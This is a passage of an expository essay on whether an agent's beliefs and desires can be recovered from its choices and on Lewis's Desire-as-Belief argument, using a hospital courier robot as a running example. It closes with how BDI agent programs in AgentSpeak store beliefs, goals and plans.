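The obvious way to find out what someone believes is to offer them bets. An observer could let the courier choose between a bet that gives it a battery charge if there is an operation and one that gives it the same charge if there isn't. Agent 1 values a charge at 1 in both states, so each bet is worth 0.5 to it and it has no preference. The observer would correctly infer that Agent 1 assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being an operation.

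Agent 2 may have no preference either. If it values a charge at 0.625 when there is an operation and 2.5 when there isn't, its two bets are worth 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The observer again infers 0.5, but agent 2's probability is 0.8. Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states, and the redescription needs this to be allowed. (A charge might be worth more on a quiet day, when the robot has longer patrols.)

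*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) discusses an example with money. Suppose someone is equally happy to bet on an event or against it when the prize is one unit of a currency. An observer who assumes that this currency is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens will infer that they give the event a probability of 1/2. Now suppose one unit of this currency buys one unit of a second currency if the event happens, but only half a unit if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that the second currency has constant value will infer a probability of 1/3 from the same bets. Neither observer can tell from the choices alone which currency, if either, is worth the same in both cases.

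As Baccelli explains, the theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 identifies an agent's beliefs from its choices only if we assume that utility is state-independent, and no choice can confirm that assumption. Given the assumption, if an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function can be combined with a utility function for outcomes to represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The axioms can't establish state-independence themselves, because they are conditions on preferences. Agents 1 and 2 have the same preferences, so either both satisfy the axioms or neither does. This applies even to the two axioms that seem to rule out state-dependence. One requires that learning the state doesn't change which of two outcomes the agent prefers, and the other that the size of a prize doesn't change which event the agent would rather bet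 on.

Describing outcomes in enough detail might make the assumption true, but the agent would then have to rank impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of drinking lemonade, which is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". Savage requires preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, so the agent must also rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. Similarly, if the courier robot's outcome were "blood reaches a patient who needs it", the robot would have to rank an act that achieves this when no patient needs blood.

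If some outcome has a constant value, however, evidence can reveal the difference. A comment under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* imagines a founder who has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but finds it more comforting to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both come to $0.9 billion. Evidence that favours success by 2:1 then raises the true chance to about 18%, which makes the company worth $1.64 billion, but it raises the comforting figure only to about 95%, or $0.95 billion. The founder will therefore accept a $1.2 billion offer for the company that should be refused. This happens because the founder moved a factor of nine from utility to probability for the company's profits but not for the buyer's money. Rescaling the value of the buyer's money in each state as well would have restored the right choice.

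Beliefs are also easier to identify when the agent can influence the state. Suppose the courier could fetch a missing surgical instrument first, which would raise agent 1's probability of an operation from 0.5 to 0.9. The average of f is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 for the ordinary trip, but 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48 for the trip with the instrument. The redescription divides each trip's value by its average, so if the trips were worth 3 and 4 to agent 1, they would be worth 3 and 2.7 to agent 2, and the robots would choose differently.

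Baccelli proves that no state-dependent alternative remains if the agent's acts can produce as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the state doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, and that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on the act chosen. Under similar conditions, choices can also identify the beliefs of some agents that don't maximise expected utility, such as one that has several probability functions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. But a set of probability functions recovered this way may reflect the agent's caution as well as its beliefs.

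### Rotating probability into utility

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids Savage's impossible acts by having no separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. Every proposition the agent thinks possible, including propositions about what the agent itself will do, has a probability P and a desirability V. V is the average desirability of the ways the proposition could come true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain conditions can be represented this way. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) also discusses how far the representation is unique, and it is much less so than Savage's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two probability functions can fit the same preferences yet differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

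The reason is easiest to see in a picture. Draw each event as an arrow from the origin with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q = P × V. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. An event's desirability is the slope of its arrow, Q/P, so the agent prefers whichever event has the steeper upward slope. Now turn the whole picture anticlockwise by an angle θ:

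P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation keeps the slopes in the same order, and so leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, as long as every arrow still points to the right of the vertical axis.

For example, suppose the courier comes to a fork. It thinks that two worlds are equally likely: L-world, where the left corridor is the better one, and R-world, where the right is. It hasn't decided which way to go, so each combination of world and corridor has a probability of 0.25. The table shows the result of a 30-degree rotation, with the new probabilities scaled to add up to 1. (Scaling P′ and Q′ together doesn't affect desirability.)

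| Event | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| L-world, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| R-world, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| R-world, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Goes left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Goes right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The robot goes left under either description. The gap between the corridors has grown from 2 to 4 in L-world and from 1 to about 1.45 in R-world. But the new beliefs are peculiar because they link the robot's direction to which world it is in, which the original beliefs did not. R-world is now 75% likely if the robot goes left, and L-world is 69% likely if it goes right. Rotation makes good events less probable and bad ones more probable, so the robot expects whichever corridor it takes to be the wrong one.

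Someone who knew that the robot believes its choice is irrelevant to the state of the corridors could reject the second description, but the robot's preferences between events don't reveal that belief.

A rotation also multiplies each world's probability by a factor, cos θ − V sin θ. Any positive factor would do in the earlier tables, but here it has to be a straight-line function of desirability, since other factors would change the ranking of events. The angle is also limited, because with desirabilities between −1 and 1, a rotation of 45 degrees would bring the best event to the vertical axis, where its probability would be zero.

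If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, even the smallest rotation pushes some event past the vertical and gives it a negative probability. Only one direction in the picture can then represent probability, which makes beliefs unique. This isn't much help with a courier that has a finite table of utilities, and nobody could confirm that desirabilities are unlimited by watching a finite number of choices.

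### Beliefs that do not come from preferences

Another response is to stop trying to derive beliefs from preferences. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* starts with two rankings of propositions, one by how likely the agent thinks they are and one by how much it prefers them. If the rankings jointly meet certain conditions, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. The chapter calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. Economists who want choices to reveal every mental state will find this approach unsatisfying, because they have to learn the likelihood ranking some other way.

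The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further, deriving the rules of probability from conditions on consistent reasoning before introducing decisions. On this approach, probability has its own role, measuring how plausible a proposition is given some information, which is a reason to call one direction in the picture "probability". But an observer still can't tell from this which probabilities a particular robot has.

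### When the agent may also be making mistakes

So far the observer has known that the agent maximises expected utility. Without that knowledge there is even more freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function (what it is after) from its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything else about how the agent decides, such as its biases and limited foresight. Even someone who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation can't recover the division. For the courier, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

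| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses sensibly, with some errors | Patients get the blood they need |
| Does the reverse of what the sensible planner would do with any given reward | Patients do not get the blood they need |
| Does what the courier does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 otherwise |
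| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier does, 0 otherwise |

Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy whatever the reward function is. So whatever policy an assistant adopts to serve the observed agent, some reward function fits the evidence and makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

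When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table can each be built from the policy with only a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest available. The reversed pair differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a courier that serves patients from one that tries to harm them and always fails.

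Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than these degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. But if a simple courier computes expected utilities from a short table, the true pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones. It can't be much simpler, though, so simplicity still doesn't identify it.

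People still judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these don't come from observation alone. A nurse relies on such an assumption when she sees the courier robot heading for ward 4 after the cancellation and concludes that it doesn't know about the change. The same trip would fit a robot that knows and wants to go there anyway, or one that knows but has a faulty planner.

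The theorem covers only what can be inferred from a policy, and a robot's owner can usually get more evidence than that. If a register changes whenever the sensors report on the operating theatre, and stays the same when an engineer changes the robot's task, it is probably a belief. The register may also feed a screen that shows staff how likely an operation is. If it shows 0.8 on many days and operations take place on half of them, either the robot is overconfident or the number isn't its degree of belief. An observer who sees only the robot's deliveries can't make this comparison. The owner still has to assume that beliefs are the states that change with the evidence, but that is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

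### Desires written as probabilities

The form of an internal state is poorer evidence than its role. Active inference, the theory in which perception and action both reduce surprise, writes an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets out the usual formula. The agent looks for the action with the highest value of

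Σ Q(*o* | *a*) × log P̃(*o*) + expected information gain

Q(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to observing *o* if it does *a*, so Q is a belief. P̃ is the preference distribution, which is higher for observations the agent likes. The second term measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change.

Suppose the courier's P̃ is 0.90 for seeing a patient receive needed blood, 0.09 for being back at the blood bank with the blood, and 0.01 for a wasted trip. The natural logarithms are about −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. We leave out the information term for now. If the robot believes that an operation is 50% likely, carrying on is worth −2.36 and turning back −2.41, so it carries on. When the porter's report lowers the probability to 0.2, carrying on is worth −3.71, so the robot turns back. It behaves like an ordinary expected-utility agent with log P̃ as its utility. Conversely, we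 can turn any utilities for a finite list of observations into a preference distribution by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

The information term makes more of a difference. If the robot can learn whether there is an operation only by going to ward 4, this term lowers the break-even probability from about 0.49 to about 0.35. The robot will then sometimes go partly to find out, even if no later decision depends on the answer. An agent that maximises reward gives up some reward to get information only when the information may lead to better choices. Wei proves a bound on how much less reward an active inference agent gets than the best possible agent. Wei also argues that the information term helps make up for a flaw in active inference planning, which evaluates actions as if later observations would not update the agent's beliefs.

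So active inference gives beliefs and desires the same mathematical form but different roles. The porter's report changes Q but leaves P̃ at 0.90 for a needed delivery, however unlikely that delivery has become. Someone who finds a probability distribution inside a machine can't assume it is a belief without checking whether it changes with the evidence.

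## Whether a belief that something is good can be a desire

An engineer who can see inside an agent can look for states that change with the evidence and call them beliefs. Some philosophers think desires are states of this kind too, because to want something is just to believe that it is good. David Lewis (1988) defended the Humean view of motivation against them in *Desire as belief*. He expressed their view as an equation, which he called Desire as Belief, and tried to prove that no rational agent could satisfy it.

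Write A° for the proposition that A is good. The thesis is that, for every proposition A,

V(A) = P(A°)

where V(A) is the strength of the agent's desire for A on a scale from 0 to 1. If the courier is 90% confident that it would be good for the blood to reach ward 4, its desire that the blood reach ward 4 has a strength of 0.9.

An artificial agent built this way would need only one store for its beliefs and desires. To change what the robot wants, an engineer would change its beliefs about what is good, either by overwriting them or giving the robot evidence. Nobody could lower the robot's confidence that the delivery is good without changing its desire to make it. When the surgeons cancelled the operation, the robot would lose the belief that the delivery is good, and that same event would be the loss of its desire to make it.

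The equation could also hold in a robot with two stores, if the program always kept them matched. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read the thesis this way, as a weaker claim about what rationality requires. A Humean can accept that requirement, since it doesn't make any belief identical to a desire. Lewis's proof, if it works, rules out both designs.

### Lewis's proof

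Lewis published a simpler version of the proof in 1996. It has three premises:

1. Desire as Belief holds before and after every change in the agent's beliefs.
2. The agent changes its beliefs by conditioning, and it can condition on any proposition that it thinks possible.
3. Learning that A is true does not change how much the agent desires A. This premise is called Invariance.

Suppose the agent learns A. By the first two premises, its desire for A is now P(A° | A). By Invariance, this equals its earlier desire for A, which was P(A°). So

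P(A° | A) = P(A°)

In other words, A and A° must be probabilistically independent. That can be true at one moment, but conditioning can destroy it. Let A be "the blood reaches ward 4", and suppose the courier starts out thinking that four cases are equally likely. It then learns "A or A°", which rules out only the last case:

| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Blood arrives, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
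| Blood arrives, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Blood does not arrive, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Blood does not arrive, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, the robot's desire for the delivery is 2/3 after this update. If the robot then learns that the blood has arrived, its confidence that the delivery is good drops to 1/2, so its desire has to drop too. But under Invariance, the desire stays at 2/3.

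The contradiction arises only for an agent that gives some probability to each of the first three cases. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) state this result in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. A robot already certain about what is good could satisfy the equation, but it would have nothing left to learn about what to want.

### Whether learning a fact changes how desirable it is

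*Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) shows that invariance follows from arithmetic if the utilities of fully specified worlds stay fixed. The desirability of A is the average of those utilities, weighted by the worlds' probabilities given A, and learning A doesn't change those probabilities. Invariance looks odd at first because people often stop wanting what they know they have.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the fixed utilities. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a proposition's desirability usually means how welcome the news of its truth would be. A tautology is never news, so its desirability is constant, and by convention it is zero. The probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of A and not-A must therefore be zero. Suppose the courier thinks the blood is 50% likely to arrive, and that arrival has a desirability of 1 and failure −1. If its confidence in arrival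 rises to 0.9 and the gap of 2 stays the same, the desirability of arrival falls to 0.2 and that of failure to −1.8. Once the courier is certain that the blood has arrived, the desirability of arrival is 0, so Invariance is false.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the numbers change because the zero point moves, but the ranking of worlds from better to worse needn't change. This answers Lewis's proof, but it makes Desire as Belief less attractive. If V(A) must always equal P(A°), then as the robot becomes certain that the blood has arrived, its degree of belief that the arrival is good has to move to whatever number counts as neutral. An engineer who keeps a fixed table of utilities has no reason to accept this, and Invariance holds for her robot. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), notes that even Jeffrey assumed Invariance in some form.

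Lewis also had a philosophical argument for Invariance. He argued that a fully specified world includes a hypothesis about what is good, so anyone judging how good that world would be can just follow that hypothesis. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a world would have to include a claim about its own goodness ("it would be good if this very world were actual"), and that someone can believe that rain would be good without accepting propositions about their own goodness.

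Bradley and List show that Desire as Belief and Invariance can both be true if the agent treats facts and values as probabilistically independent. In their construction, a world pairs a complete set of non-evaluative facts with a complete set of evaluative ones. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two sets, so learning a non-evaluative fact never changes what the agent thinks is good. The agent never learns a proposition that mixes facts and values, such as "A or A°".

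For the courier, this protection is too strong if it applies to every desire. The news of the cancellation is purely factual, so it couldn't lower the robot's confidence that "the blood reaches ward 4" is good, and the robot would still want to deliver. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts. That version gives the right answer, because the robot can keep its belief that it is good for blood to reach a patient who needs it, while its desire for this delivery falls because the delivery is now unlikely to achieve that. Its final desires would then be beliefs about value, and its derived desires would depend on beliefs about both value and facts.

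Bradley and List allow that facts and values are sometimes not independent, and they think Invariance loses its appeal in those cases. For example, an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting might prefer a decathlon scoring system that favours high-jumpers, but might prefer the opposite after learning that they will run well.

### Changing what "good" means

Lewis assumed that A° is the same proposition whatever the agent believes and wants. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, drop this assumption. They require only that in each state of mind the agent might be in, some proposition has a probability equal to the agent's desire for A. When the courier learns "A or A°", the sentence "the delivery is good" may come to express a different proposition, whose probability needn't be 2/3.

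Lewis thought this was too easy, because if an agent's degrees of belief cover the whole range from 0 to 1, some proposition will always have the right probability, and nothing makes that proposition a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious ethical theories have this form. On the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A, so its content depends on the speaker's attitudes. On some consequentialist theories, the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness according to the agent's own probabilities, so the content of "this act is right" depends on those probabilities.

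The reply preserves the equation of desires with beliefs about what is good, but it gives an engineer little of the benefit expected from keeping both in a single store. If the entry "the delivery is good" reports the robot's own approval, overwriting the entry makes the report false without changing the approval.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, keeps Lewis's equation but argues that Lewis drew the cases wrongly. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good, so Desire as Belief gives H a desirability of 1 and not-H a desirability of 0. Averaging over the two then gives V(A) = P(H | A), and since V(A) is also P(A°),

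P(A°) = P(H | A)

So the probability that the delivery is good is the probability that things turn out well, given that the blood arrives. Learning that the blood arrives can't change a probability already conditional on it, so the independence that Lewis said would break still holds.

But then "the delivery is good" can't be an ordinary proposition with its own fixed place in the table. Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a different, and controversial, argument against the thesis. But the four cases support Lewis, because the probability of any proposition that occupies the "good" rows rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

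We can avoid the problem by dropping A° and writing V(A) = P(H | A). Lewis called a view of this form "comparatively simple and unproblematic". He took it to mean that all rational agents share one objective good, whereas Campbell allows each agent to have its own H. Engineers often build agents of this kind. If H is "patients get the blood they need", the strength of the courier's desire for each possible step equals the probability it assigns to that step leading to H. Everything it wants follows from its beliefs except its choice of H as the target.

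In 1989, Huw Price proposed another repair, setting V(A) equal to P(A° | A). In the table, this conditional probability is 1/2 before and after the update, so there is no contradiction. According to Campbell, Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to the view that everyone has the same objective good.

### Supposing an action instead of learning about it

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest three other ways to avoid Lewis's conclusion. The best known is to switch to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Lewis's proof uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. The two theories can differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. If desires follow the causal formula, learning A can change how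 desirable A is, and the proof fails at Invariance.

Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains the difference between conditioning and imaging by picturing an agent's degrees of belief as mud spread over a table, where each point is a possible world. To condition on A, the agent wipes away all the mud outside the region where A is true. To suppose A by imaging, it slides each bit of that mud to the nearest point inside the region.

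Conditioning and imaging give different results for the courier's numbers after the update. Conditioning on arrival removes the third case and leaves the two arrival cases equally likely, so arrival is good with probability 1/2. Imaging moves the third case's 1/3 to the nearest world in which the blood arrives. In the third case the arrival would have been good, so the 1/3 is added to the first case and the total is 2/3, which equals P(A°). Collins proves that Desire as Belief holds under imaging if there are two levels of goodness and "A is good" means that the nearest A-world is good. He recommends conditioning for real news and imaging for evaluating options.

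Williams argues that causal decision theory does not always avoid the contradiction. He replaces the step in which the agent learns A with one in which it supposes A, and considers an agent that knows the objective chances. If supposing A means using the chances given A, Lewis's independence condition reappears for chances and leads to the same contradiction. Supposing A by imaging instead avoids this result, but Williams thinks it gives bad advice. In one example, someone who declines to play a game gets one sweet, while someone who plays gets two, unless every flip in a long series of fair coin flips lands heads, in which case they go to hell. On some theories of conditionals, we can be certain that the coins would not all land heads if we played, even though the chance isn't zero. An agent that uses imaging then ignores the risk of hell and plays for the extra sweet. This objection depends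 on those theories, but Williams expects similar problems whenever imaging and chances give different results.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express what the anti-Humean means. The first reply is weaker for a robot that stores exact probabilities and conditions on every message than it is for people. Williams prefers to question the second premise. A rational agent might never receive "A or A°" as all of its new information, and it might be impossible to learn a pure fact without also changing one's view of what is good. But an engineer who relied on this would have to ensure that no message, or combination of messages, ever ruled out only the fourth case.

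### When belief is all or nothing

Many programs store beliefs without probabilities. Desire as Belief is then the thesis that the agent desires A if and only if it believes A°. Collins (1988), in *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, showed that this version also conflicts with plausible rules for revising such beliefs.

An example shows the conflict. Suppose the courier has no opinion about whether the blood will arrive or whether that would be good. It learns from a reliable source that the blood will arrive only if that is good. It still doesn't believe that arrival is good, since the blood may never arrive, so by the thesis it has no desire for arrival. Then it learns that the blood has arrived and concludes that arrival is good, so by the thesis it now desires arrival. But according to Invariance, learning of the arrival could not have created this desire.

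This argument uses no probabilities and assumes only that when an agent learns something compatible with its beliefs, it adds this to them and draws the consequences. The standard AGM postulates for belief revision also require this. The robot's reasoning seems sensible, so the problem here comes from combining the thesis with Invariance. A programmer who wants the robot to infer what is good from what happens must allow some desires to appear only after the desired events have happened.

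### Desire as expected goodness

Lewis's simple thesis has another problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance: it allows only two levels of goodness, good and not good. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the thesis equates the strength of a desire with a probability, which can't exceed 1. If we are 90% sure that saving Ann is good and 95% sure that saving both is good, the thesis makes saving both only about 6% more desirable. The problem is worse with six friends in the water. For saving all six to be six times as desirable as saving one, we could be no more than 1/6 confident that saving any one of them would be good.

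Collins considers the thesis that an agent desires A to degree *x* if and only if it is certain that A is good to degree *x*. This thesis allows for degrees of goodness, but it fails when the agent is uncertain how good A is. Suppose the courier thinks a delivery's goodness is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. It should desire the delivery to degree 0.5, the average. But the thesis allows this only if the courier is certain that the goodness is 0.5, which it has ruled out.

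Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational agent desires things to the extent of their expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ *g* × P(the world is good to degree *g*, given A)

This is the usual formula for expected utility, with goodness in place of utility. If we read the courier robot's utilities as degrees of goodness, the cancellation message changed the expected goodness of carrying on from positive to negative. The robot's desire to carry on changed because its beliefs changed, and the robot didn't need a separate belief that carrying on is good.

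Broome's thesis is consistent with conditioning, and both Humeans and their opponents can accept it. They disagree about what makes a world good, and Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine this. Bradley and Stefánsson are puzzled that the formula seems to imply Invariance, which they think is false. It seems to do so because learning A doesn't change probabilities given A. They solve the puzzle by letting the zero point move as the agent learns, which changes the set of worlds at each level of goodness. The puzzle doesn't arise with a fixed table of utilities.

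They also defend a thesis closer to Lewis's, on which the agent has a belief about how good A itself is and desires A to the degree that she expects it to be good. An earlier draft of their paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), explains that the content of these beliefs must also change as the agent learns, because otherwise Lewis's result about conditionals would apply to them.

Lewis's proof therefore rules out only a specific way of treating desires as beliefs about what is good. It rules out an agent that gives every proposition its own fixed "this is good" entry, updates all the entries by conditioning, and has each one match a desire measured on a fixed scale. An engineer can still let the courier robot learn which complete outcomes are good and calculate its other desires from that. Evidence about value then directly changes the robot's motivation.

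But the consistency of the equation doesn't make the belief a desire. The stock monitor in the blood bank could have the same expectations about what is good and do nothing about them. The courier acts on its expectations because its planner chooses the action expected to be best. An engineer could make the planner choose the action expected to be worst without changing any of the courier's beliefs about what is good.

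### Desires as beliefs about reasons

The philosopher Alex Gregory argues that desires are beliefs. On his view, to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about, that is, a consideration that really counts in favour of doing so (Gregory 2022). His book *Desire as Belief* (2021) compares desire to disbelief. Disbelieving something is believing that it is false, rather than having a special attitude towards it, and desiring something is likewise having a belief with a special content.

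One of Gregory's main arguments accepts both the Humean premise that only desires, together with beliefs about means, motivate action and the anti-Humean premise that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate it. Both premises can be true if those beliefs *are* desires. His other main argument starts from the claim that believing you have a reason to do something makes it more rational to do it, and so does wanting to do it. If desires are beliefs about reasons, one explanation covers both.

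Lewis's proof doesn't apply directly to Gregory's view, because on that view the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the agent believes the reason to be, not on how confident it is that the reason exists. But an agent unsure of a reason's weight would still need a rule for combining the possible weights. Expected weight would be a natural choice, and it would bring the view close to Broome's.

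The view also gives a different answer about the stock monitor, which may believe that the delivery is good without believing that *it* has a reason to deliver anything. According to Milona's review of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind*, Gregory thinks a state counts as a belief about reasons partly because of its role, which includes responding to means-end reasoning and tending to motivate. Animals' states only approximate this role, so animals have desire-like states. By the same standard, a flag that only switches on a robot's motors would not be a desire.

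You can believe that you have a reason to do something and apparently not want to do it. Gregory gives the example of Sarah, who says that there are good reasons for her to give to charity but that she doesn't want to. She may mean that she wants *not* to give, in which case she has conflicting desires to give and not to give. Milona answers with Kunal, who is exhausted and doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen but goes because he thinks he has most reason to. Kunal doesn't deny having some desire to help, but he says that his judgement is what moves him.

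Milona finds the opposite case more troubling. Someone hot and thirsty feels strongly drawn to a vat of creamy red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie. They know that it would taste awful and that they have no reason to drink it. If this pull is a desire, it is not a belief about reasons, unless the person believes both that they have a weighty reason to drink the paint and that they have none. Gregory (2021, p. 99) does allow for some conflict of this kind, because beliefs can be "recalcitrant", persisting after someone has consciously reflected and rejected them. For example, someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals but still act on the opposite view. Milona doubts that the person by the vat is that incoherent. Gregory could also say that the pull is only thirst and not a desire.

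The main rival view treats a desire as something like a perception, in which an object appears valuable. The paint can then still look good to someone who knows it isn't, just as an illusion can persist after someone recognizes it. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that this view better explains how desires respond to evidence than Gregory's, which overestimates how sensitive they are to it.

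If Gregory is right, reasoning can change even final desires. Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory allows this only if the reasoning starts from another desire. Gregory argues that many desires, such as the desire for health, are neither clearly final nor clearly derived until we think about them, so it would be strange if reasoning could change only the derived ones. On Gregory's view, if the courier robot accepted that nobody needs the blood but still wanted to take it to ward 4, its mistake would be in belief and not just in planning, because it would still believe it had a reason to go after giving up the belief that the reason was based on.

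## How agent programs store beliefs, goals and plans

Programmers usually store an agent's beliefs and desires separately, whether or not a desire could be a belief about what is good. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which has a separate store for each of the three. It usually also has a library of plans that people write in advance and the program chooses from as it runs.

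### From Bratman's planners to Jason

The design grew out of Michael Bratman's account of intentions as plans that resist reconsideration. In his account, agents also start with incomplete plans. The courier can decide to take blood to ward 4 and choose a lift only when it reaches the lifts and knows which ones are working.

In the 1980s, Michael Georgeff and colleagues at the research institute SRI International built the Procedural Reasoning System, which completes plans in this way by looking up a stored procedure for each new goal or piece of news. Anand Rao turned the idea into a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), in 1996. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* traces the language to the Procedural Reasoning System and a related system called dMARS. Rao meant the language mainly to connect the theory with working programs. Jason, a later interpreter, runs agents written in an extended version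 of AgentSpeak.

Rao and Georgeff had already published a general control loop in 1995. Omicini and Piunti, in *Programming Intentional Agents*, set it out: the program generates options from a queue of events, deliberates about them, updates its intentions, executes a step and collects new events. In AgentSpeak, a cycle runs as follows. (The stack in step 5 follows the description in *BDI Agent Architectures A Survey*.)

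1. The agent takes in messages and sensor readings and updates its beliefs.
2. Every change of belief and every new goal joins the queue of events, and the agent picks one event.
3. It finds the relevant plans, whose trigger matches the event.
4. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context (a condition on the agent's beliefs) holds at that moment.
5. It selects one applicable plan. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If the event was a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the stack of plans that make up the existing intention.
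6. It picks an intention and carries out the next step of the topmost plan, which may be a physical action or a new subgoal.

### The courier's delivery plan

Here is part of a plan library for the courier:

```
+operation(Ward) : true
   <- !deliver(blood, Ward).

+!deliver(blood, Ward) : operation(Ward) & in_stock(blood)
   <- collect(blood);
      !reach(Ward);
      hand_over(blood, Ward).

+!reach(Ward) : working(east_lift)
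   <- ride(east_lift, Ward).

+!reach(Ward) : working(west_lift)
   <- ride(west_lift, Ward).
```

Each plan has its trigger before the colon, its context between the colon and the arrow, and its body after the arrow. A plus sign marks an addition, an exclamation mark a goal to achieve, and a capital letter a variable. When the robot comes to believe that there is an operation on ward 4, the first plan gives it the goal of delivering blood there. The robot can use the second plan to achieve that goal as long as it believes that there is an operation and that blood is in stock.

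According to McNeill (2013), in *Multi-agent Semantic Web Systems*, the agent has to believe a plan's context when it chooses the plan. It doesn't test the context again while it carries out the body. Suppose the surgeons cancel the operation after the robot has collected the blood. The robot deletes `operation(ward4)` from its beliefs, which creates an event, but no plan in the library is triggered by that event. In the next cycle, the robot takes up the subgoal of reaching ward 4 and tests whether the east lift is working. It is, so the robot rides up and hands over the blood, because nothing in the program makes it check again whether it believes there is an operation.

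A breakdown could stop the robot from making the trip. *An AgentSpeak Meta-interpreter and Its Applications* describes an execution cycle in which an agent whose plan fails looks for another applicable plan, and passes the failure upwards if there isn't one. If both lifts were out of order, the robot would fail to reach the ward and look for another way to deliver the blood. It would then test again for an operation, find none, and give up.

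The programmer can add a plan for the cancellation:

```
-operation(Ward) : true
   <- .drop_intention(deliver(blood, Ward));
      !return(blood).
```

This works for a robot with one reason for the trip. If the courier also believed the ward's refrigerator was short of blood, it would wrongly turn back unless the programmer had thought of that reason and written it into the context. A commitment strategy that drops intentions only when the agent believes them achieved or impossible would not help either, because the delivery is still possible.

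An AgentSpeak program stores its beliefs and goals separately, but the two are only partly separable. If an engineer changes `operation(ward4)` to `operation(ward6)` before the robot reacts to the belief, the robot goes to ward 6. Once the robot has reacted, its intention already contains "ward4", and changing the belief doesn't redirect the robot.

The program also has no entry for the robot's final desire that patients get the blood they need. The programmer wrote the first plan with that desire in mind, and the plan combines it with the belief that deliveries help fulfill it. An engineer who wants the robot to care more about patients therefore has no single line to edit. Like the control gain in the corridor example, a stored plan mixes what the agent wants with beliefs about what its actions do.

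### How beliefs shape goals

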